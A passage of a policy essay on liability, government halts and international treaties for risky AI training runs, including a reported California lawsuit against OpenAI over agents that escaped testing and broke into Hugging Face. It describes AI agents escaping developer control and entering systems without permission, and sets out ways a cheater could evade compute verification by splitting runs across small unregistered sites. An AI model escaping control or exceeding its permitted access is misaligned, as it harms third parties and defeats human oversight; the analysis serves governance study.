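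Europe has a similar gap. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent accidents have revived the debate over who is responsible for harm during testing. Members of the European Parliament disagree about bringing liability rules back. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that one Green member argued that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative.

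### Can an abandoned threshold prove carelessness?

Suppose Dunlin had once promised to stop if a model failed this test, then deleted the promise a year before the attack. The port's lawyers would want to show the jury the old policy. American courts often admit a company's internal rules as evidence, though those rules do not by themselves set the legal standard of care.

The old policy would be good evidence that Dunlin foresaw the danger and thought stopping was practical. It would be weaker evidence that stopping was still reasonable a year later, because Dunlin might by then have better safeguards or have learned that the test was unreliable, so its reasons for the change would matter. Anthropic cited inconclusive tests and competition when it dropped its promise to pause, and a jury might find the first reason more persuasive.

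Courts generally do not accept safety improvements made after an accident as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. That rule would not protect a company that weakened its safety policy before the accident. But if abandoned thresholds count as evidence of negligence, a developer that never set one would avoid that evidence. Juries could correct for this by also considering what thresholds other careful developers used.

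### When the harm is larger than the company

Even victims who win in court can collect only what the company can pay. Suppose Dunlin can pay at most $200 billion, including insurance. If it continues its run, there is a 0.2% chance of a disaster that does $5 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 billion. Halting would remove the danger and cost $2 billion, so it is worthwhile. But Dunlin's expected damages are only 0.2% of $200 billion, or $400 million, so it expects to save money by continuing, even if every victim is certain to win.

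Real developers have a lot of money, but not enough for a disaster of this size. Mowshowitz calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. Anthropic could try to sell more shares, but investors might not want to buy into a company that had just caused a catastrophe.

Insurance could raise the amount available to victims, and it would give insurers a reason to check whether a run was safe. But OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of coverage for emerging AI risks by late 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic has told investors even the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Insurers are also removing AI coverage from ordinary business policies. By mid-2026 they had filed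 2,369 exclusions for generative AI across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has required nuclear reactor owners to carry insurance, and owners must now also contribute to a shared pool if any of them has a serious accident. The insurance and the pool together provide about $16 billion, and the law limits the industry's liability to roughly that amount. A similar pool for AI would not cover a $5 trillion disaster, but it would give each developer a financial interest in its rivals stopping dangerous runs.

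### Charging for a disaster that did not happen

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes a more radical proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. A company would owe punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. That way, it would pay for the risk while it still had the money.

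Suppose Dunlin's run also has an 8% chance of causing a smaller accident that does $1 billion of harm. The disaster would leave $4.8 trillion of losses that Dunlin could not pay, so the expected unpaid loss is $9.6 billion. To make Dunlin pay for that if the smaller accident happens, a court would divide $9.6 billion by 8% and award $120 billion in punitive damages.

| Expected amounts, in billions of dollars | Everyone's loss | Dunlin pays, ordinary damages | Dunlin pays, with punitive damages |
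|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller accident | 0.08 | 0.08 | 9.68 |
| Disaster | 10.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Total | 10.08 | 0.48 | 10.08 |
| Better choice if a halt costs 2.00 | Halt | Continue | Halt |

The calculation requires a court to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If the jury thought the chance of disaster was 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would fall to $12 billion. Dunlin's expected payments would then be about $1.4 billion, so it would continue the run. Each side would hire experts to argue for an estimate that helped its case.

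Current law is another obstacle. Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that American courts require proof of negligence and greatly limit punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the victim's loss would be constitutional, and Dunlin's would be 120 times. Weil also wants strict liability. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil wants compulsory insurance too, with requirements that increase with a model's dangerous abilities.

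Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In a reply to readers, Weil accepts that this danger is real. He would base the punitive damages largely on how closely the two risks are connected, so a company would pay most for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. This is sensible in theory, but the jury would have to estimate another number.

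In an article for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil disputes some critics' conclusion that lawsuits cannot deal with very large harms, arguing that courts can adjust the rules on damages. But in another article for the institute, he concedes that his method works poorly for catastrophes that are unlikely to come with a warning. He also writes that it would be neither fair nor practical to charge a company for accidents at rivals that hurried to keep up with it. Both limits are strong reasons not to rely on liability alone for frontier training runs.

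### California v. OpenAI

The most important case so far is California's suit against OpenAI, brought on November 16, 2026, over the July break-in at Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, violated its own internal policies, and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

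California makes two legal claims against OpenAI, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state accuses OpenAI of misleading people about safety and letting agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. It also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, meaning that it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, and argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

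Neither claim is for negligence, so California does not have to prove how much a particular victim lost. A win for California would show that a state can hold a developer responsible for unsafe training and testing before release. It would not settle whether a victim like the port could collect damages for a company's failure to halt a run.

The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named, the total would be $400,000, and even if it counted each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack as a separate violation, $3.5 million. The other remedies matter more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the state wants to force OpenAI to use monitoring systems and secure test environments. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct,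 though profits from an unreleased research model may be hard to identify.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem at every major AI company, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a weak defense for the same reason the tugboat owners' defense was. No court had ruled on the allegations when International Business Times UK covered the case.

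Other plaintiffs want judges to halt development before more harm occurs. On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Athrappully reports that they want to immediately ban each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the motion was still pending in November.

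If these requests succeeded, courts would decide which runs to stop. But a judge would probably hesitate to halt a whole industry under a law about unfair business practices.

### Should obeying the rules be a defense?

The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. This rule fits the Hugging Face break-in well because it does not seem to depend on whether the developer had released the model. If the final text gives careful developers no defense, the rule will amount to strict liability for escaped agents. It might not apply when a hacker uses a model to attack a hospital, since the model would be doing what its user intended.

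Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

Some legislators would instead limit developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, described in VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025), offered developers a shield from lawsuits if they disclosed information about how they trained and specified their models. A shield gives companies a reason to disclose more and protects a company that followed every rule from being judged in hindsight by a jury, but a company can disclose a danger without removing it.

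In American law, following a safety regulation is usually evidence that a company took care, but the company can still be held liable. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the most rigorous federal approval of a medical device blocks many state lawsuits over its safety, but in 2009 it ruled that approval of a drug's label does not block suits over inadequate warnings. If Congress licensed training runs without saying whether a license blocks lawsuits, it could take years for companies and victims to find out.

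Amodei would let victims sue even a company that had followed the rules. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. This negligence standard is milder than strict liability and possibly milder than the SAFE draft. Both he and Mowshowitz reject the idea that liability alone can ensure safety.

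A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that companies should work out how to make their systems safe rather than follow a checklist. It favors strict liability and answers the objection that this would inhibit innovation by pointing out that developers would pay only for harm they caused.

### When the government made the mistake

People harmed by a run that officials failed to stop would have little chance of making the government pay. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for some negligence by its employees, but it excludes decisions that involve policy judgment. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to block claims that aviation officials had carelessly certified an airliner that later caught fire in flight. California law also protects public bodies from damages for failing to enforce a law.

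The exception does not protect an official who ignores a specific legal duty. In 1988 the Supreme Court allowed a suit by the family of a baby who had caught polio from a vaccine, because they claimed that regulators had licensed the vaccine without required safety data. The wording of an AI law would therefore matter. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary *may* suspend a run, so a decision not to suspend one would probably be immune from suit. If a law said the Secretary *must* suspend any run that crossed a threshold, victims might be able to sue if the Secretary failed to do so.

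If officials halted a run for no good reason, the company would also have trouble getting compensation. It could ask a court to cancel the order, but courts reviewing federal agencies' decisions generally cannot award damages. The Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, but a temporary restriction often does not count as a taking. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. A developer whose run was stopped for three months would still have its chips and its last checkpoint. It would have a much stronger claim if officials seized the model's weights for their own use.

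Congress could choose to compensate companies for mistaken halts. This would make officials consider the cost of a false alarm, and companies might report dangers more readily if a report could not ruin them. But if the money came out of the regulator's own budget, officials might be afraid to stop a run because a mistake could cost the agency billions. A fund that all frontier developers paid into would avoid that problem, though it should not pay a company that hid evidence or created the danger through carelessness.

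### Blame that nobody can collect

Dividing the decision can also reduce what victims receive. Suppose the port lost $100 million, and a regulator had approved Dunlin's run on the advice of an outside evaluator. A jury finds Dunlin 40% at fault, the evaluator 10% and the regulator 50%. If each pays only its own share and the regulator is immune, the port gets $50 million. If the evaluator is also a small nonprofit with no money, the port gets $40 million.

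Under joint and several liability, the port could collect the full $100 million from Dunlin, which could then try to recover the evaluator's share. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would allow this among the companies that supply and use a model. If responsibility were divided by fault, as Amodei prefers, the port could receive less, depending on how the law treated immune or bankrupt parties. Dunlin would have a reason to stop a run that officials had wrongly approved if it had to pay for their mistake, though making it pay may seem unfair.

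Individuals can escape blame as well. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration, and in 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him.

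## What if the risky run is in another country?

An American regulator has little power over a training run in China, but agents that escaped from it could attack American computers as easily as Chinese ones. Any government that takes responsibility for halting dangerous runs must also decide what to do about runs it cannot stop.

### How far a national order reaches

A government can give orders to companies based in its territory and cut the power to computers there. Suppose the United States orders Curlew, the invented developer whose model can break into well-defended systems, to halt. The order would bind Curlew's managers even if the company rented its chips in Norway, but it would not affect a Chinese company training a similar model in China. If that company rented American chips in a third country, Washington could pressure the supplier. In November the Commerce Department tightened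 its export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips this way, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

Like a company, a country that halts alone can delay the most advanced models only by about the length of its lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, the next closest competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

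These limits weaken the case for relying on a national halt, but they also add a reason to give governments part of the responsibility. A company cannot sign a treaty, demand to inspect a foreign data center, or impose sanctions on a country that breaks an agreement.

### Would an American halt hand China the lead?

The usual argument against an American halt is that China would keep going, overtake the United States, and gain a military and economic advantage. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense research group, argues that China would benefit if everyone else slowed down because it is behind in models and hardware.

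How soon China could overtake the United States depends on the size of the gap, and estimates vary. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September Trump said the United States was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half". He has an obvious reason to boast, and the six-month estimate dates from 2025. The Korea Times' opinion article *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75% and China's at 15%, but gives no source.

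If those shares are right, the United States has five times as much computing power as China. If each country devoted the same fraction of it to a single run, one that took the United States two months would take China ten, so the United States could wait almost eight months and still finish first. This is only a rough guide, because China could concentrate its chips on one run. Chinese companies could also steal an American model's weights or train their own models on its answers.

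On any of these estimates, a halt of two or six weeks would leave the United States ahead, but a year-long halt of the whole American industry might not. The argument about China is therefore much stronger against a long national pause than against a power to stop one dangerous run. The argument also depends on the winner being able to control what it had built. Beall (2025) told a House committee that America would out-compete China commercially and militarily, but he also said that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived".

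### Do export controls buy time for caution?

Amodei would respond to competition with China by first widening the lead of democracies over autocracies. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting that lead to be "as large as possible", which would give democracies room to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and do more to prevent the theft and copying of models. Testifying for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to chips and the tools to make them was the most significant factor the United States could control.

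If export controls extended America's lead from six months to twelve, its developers could halt for up to twice as long before China caught up. But the extra time makes people safer only if someone uses it to slow down. Trump treats the lead as a reason to keep going, and said after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Smuggling also weakens the controls. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, into China. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators generally agree that more restrictions will only push the country's companies to become self-sufficient. If the commentators are right, the controls delay China's progress now but leave Washington with less to offer later, since China would have less reason to accept inspections in exchange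 for American chips if it made enough good ones itself.

### A treaty to stop every large run

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a complete draft treaty. The institute is a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and both countries would have to agree to any decision. A technical body under the council would do the daily work.

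The main rules depend on how much computation a run uses:

| Computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Ban |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model older than the treaty | Ban |

The ban would apply to new models trained with more than a tenth of the EU's compute threshold, or a hundredth of California's. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, was trained with about three times that limit. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already exceeded it, and people could keep using those under the ban.

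The treaty would therefore stop every frontier run, regardless of test results. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Test results would matter only for medium-sized runs. Developers of those runs would have to submit their code and data for review and use approved methods, and the technical body could ask for checkpoints. If a model's abilities or behavior looked worrying, the body could order a pause and decide when training could resume.

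To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a registered facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Under favorable assumptions, each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Sixteen would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so breaking the ban with an unregistered group would be impractically slow.

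Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them. Inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun the work that owners declared to check for secret training. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to turn those chips off.

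The treaty would also restrict some research, including research into better ways to train general-purpose models and more efficient AI chips. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The technical body could exempt activities such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests, even above the computation limit. Inspections of military and intelligence data centers could be less intrusive.

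### What happens to a country that cheats?

Under the draft, any member could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site. If the council agreed, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council acts only by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own soil. To make up for this, the draft relies on each country's spies and on whistleblowers, who could claim asylum abroad.

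A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage a data center with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb it. The draft allows this even against countries that never joined. The attacker would have to state publicly what would end the operation and could not use it to take territory or change a government.

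This is the most dangerous part of the plan, because an attack on a data center in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war far deadlier than many AI accidents. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks would be escalatory but argue that the threat has to be credible because a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. They also point out that sanctions failed to stop North Korea's nuclear weapons program after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their proposed treaty would require a country that leaves to give a year's notice and to give up or disable its large groups of chips.

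Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The world would lose useful AI, possibly for decades, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections might expose secrets, and companies and investors would lose money. The restrictions would end only when conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous, for example after years of success in aligning models. Even then, either the United States or China could veto lifting the restrictions.

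### A pause built into the chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system for temporarily halting training runs above a compute threshold. Most of its mechanisms come from earlier work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but it relies more on hardware than that work did. For example, chips could have a built-in limit on computation or need a regularly renewed license to keep working. Governments would also track chips from factory to user, check who was buying them, and limit production and exports.

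The proposal separates setting the rules, enforcing them and checking compliance. It compares the rules to a tax code, enforcement to an employer withholding tax from wages, and compliance checks to an audit. A limit inside the chip works like withholding because it acts before anyone can cheat. An expert panel would revise the threshold, lowering it when developers learned to reach the same performance with less computation.

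Controls that disable AI chips could stop a run without an order, persuasion or an airstrike, but the technology is not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that controls strong enough to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might take only months. Millions of existing chips have no such controls.

Both plans would take most of the decisions away from developers:

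| Task | Draft treaty | Compute Pause Button |
|---|---|---|
| Detect danger | National agencies find the chips; foreign inspectors and the technical body monitor their use | Chip sellers and governments track chips; auditors check the records |
| Decide to stop | The treaty, for every large run; the technical body, for a medium one | International rules, through a threshold |
| Carry out the stop | Each country within its borders; other countries if it refuses | The chips where possible; otherwise regulators |
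| Decide to resume | The technical body for a paused run; the United States and China for the ban | Whoever sets the threshold, with expert advice |
| Answer for the result | Countries to one another; researchers to their own governments | Companies to regulators, which can fine them or seize chips |

A developer would still have to obey, but its judgment about its own model would hardly matter, and many harmless runs would stop along with the dangerous ones.

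### What inspectors could miss

Large data centers are hard to hide. An H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so 100,000 of them need as much as a small city. Satellites can see the power lines and the heat. Smaller sites are harder to find. The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates, along with the same arithmetic for a run of 10²⁶ operations.

| H100s in a secret site | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Could other countries find it? |
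|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Almost certainly |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | With difficulty |

A site of 1,000 chips might escape notice and break the treaty's limit in under two weeks. The same site would need three years to complete a run as large as the ones California regulates, which gives a whistleblower or a spy time to expose it. Verification is therefore much better at catching a frontier-sized run than at enforcing the treaty's lower limit.

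Better training methods would erode that advantage. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer would need only 1/27 as much after three years, so the secret site could match today's three-year run in about six weeks. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. The draft treaty restricts research as well as chips mainly because of such improvements.

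Research is much harder to inspect than a data center. The leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a new method without anyone noticing.

A cheat could also split a run among many small sites. A thousand chips could be spread across 63 sites of no more than 16 chips each, and none of those sites would have to register on its own. The draft treaty counts chips that work together over a network as one group wherever they are, but inspectors would first have to discover the connection. Slow links between sites make this kind of training difficult, so the treaty would also restrict research that would make it easier. Sales records and informants would probably help inspectors find these sites more than satellites would.

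Governments may find it hardest to verify what finished models are doing. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think it was obvious that existing models could do much to bring superintelligence closer, so their draft treaty focuses on training. Claude has since taken on much more of Anthropic's research, so governments that adopted the treaty now might have to monitor the use of existing models too. Scher and colleagues warned that such monitoring would become harder, or even impossible, the longer governments waited.

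### Could global enforcement become a tyranny?

An organization that can find every large group of chips, question researchers and authorize attacks could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse centralized chips, monitored training and lists of researchers to control their own people. If one country abuses its power to halt runs, a company or scientist can at least move abroad, but moving would not help under a global system.

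Their main reply is that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they write, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They also suggest keeping officials' legal powers narrow, being open about how those powers are used, and sharing control among several countries. Many of the methods are already used for other dangers. International inspectors have more than 1,400 cameras monitoring nuclear material, and this has not led to a world government.

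The comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is close and a few people could control it. Someone who doubts either would be accepting real surveillance to prevent a speculative danger. The safeguards also fit poorly with the council in the draft. Its two initial members have only about a fifth of the world's people, and one does not hold competitive national elections. Adding members would represent more people, but if each new member had a veto, the council might be unable to act against anyone.

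### What the United States and China have agreed

Global coordination is the third step in the plan Amodei published in September. He wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. TechRadar reports that he raised the idea of a global pause but thought an agreement on one was unlikely.

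China's public response was hostile. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, as calling the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". This reaction was predictable, because the plan asks for China's cooperation while trying to keep it behind. In a letter to a Singapore newspaper, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci argues that Amodei would do better to emphasize what both countries stand to lose.

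On September 26, however, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, China and the United States published nearly identical terms, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, points out that they did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information they would share.

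The leaders' remarks went further than the written terms, though in different directions:

| | Written terms | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| September, Washington | A dialogue on risks and benefits; a channel for incidents | Xi wanted AI development to stay "always under human control"; Trump refused to slow down |
| November, Shenzhen | More cooperation on AI, according to China's official account | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in AI's military decisions |

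The September remarks come from Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) and CBS News. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes China's account of the November meeting, and CNA noted at the time that the White House had not yet released its own account. Bessent described the military understanding in a television interview, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That understanding resembles a narrower agreement from November 2024, when the two countries said they would not let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

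None of the published terms limits training or lets either country inspect the other's data centers. The channel could still prevent a disaster. If American AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the attack for an act of war, and a quick call could clear that up. But Washington would have to know whose agents they were, and in July even OpenAI did not at first recognize its own agents.

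Scher and colleagues recommend hotlines like this as an early step toward their treaty. Later steps would include confidential reports on data centers and advance notice of large training runs, well before either country accepted a limit. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American policy group, wants the government to use the new dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. The two countries could begin that work before agreeing to halt any run, and they would struggle to trust each other to stop one later if they skipped it.
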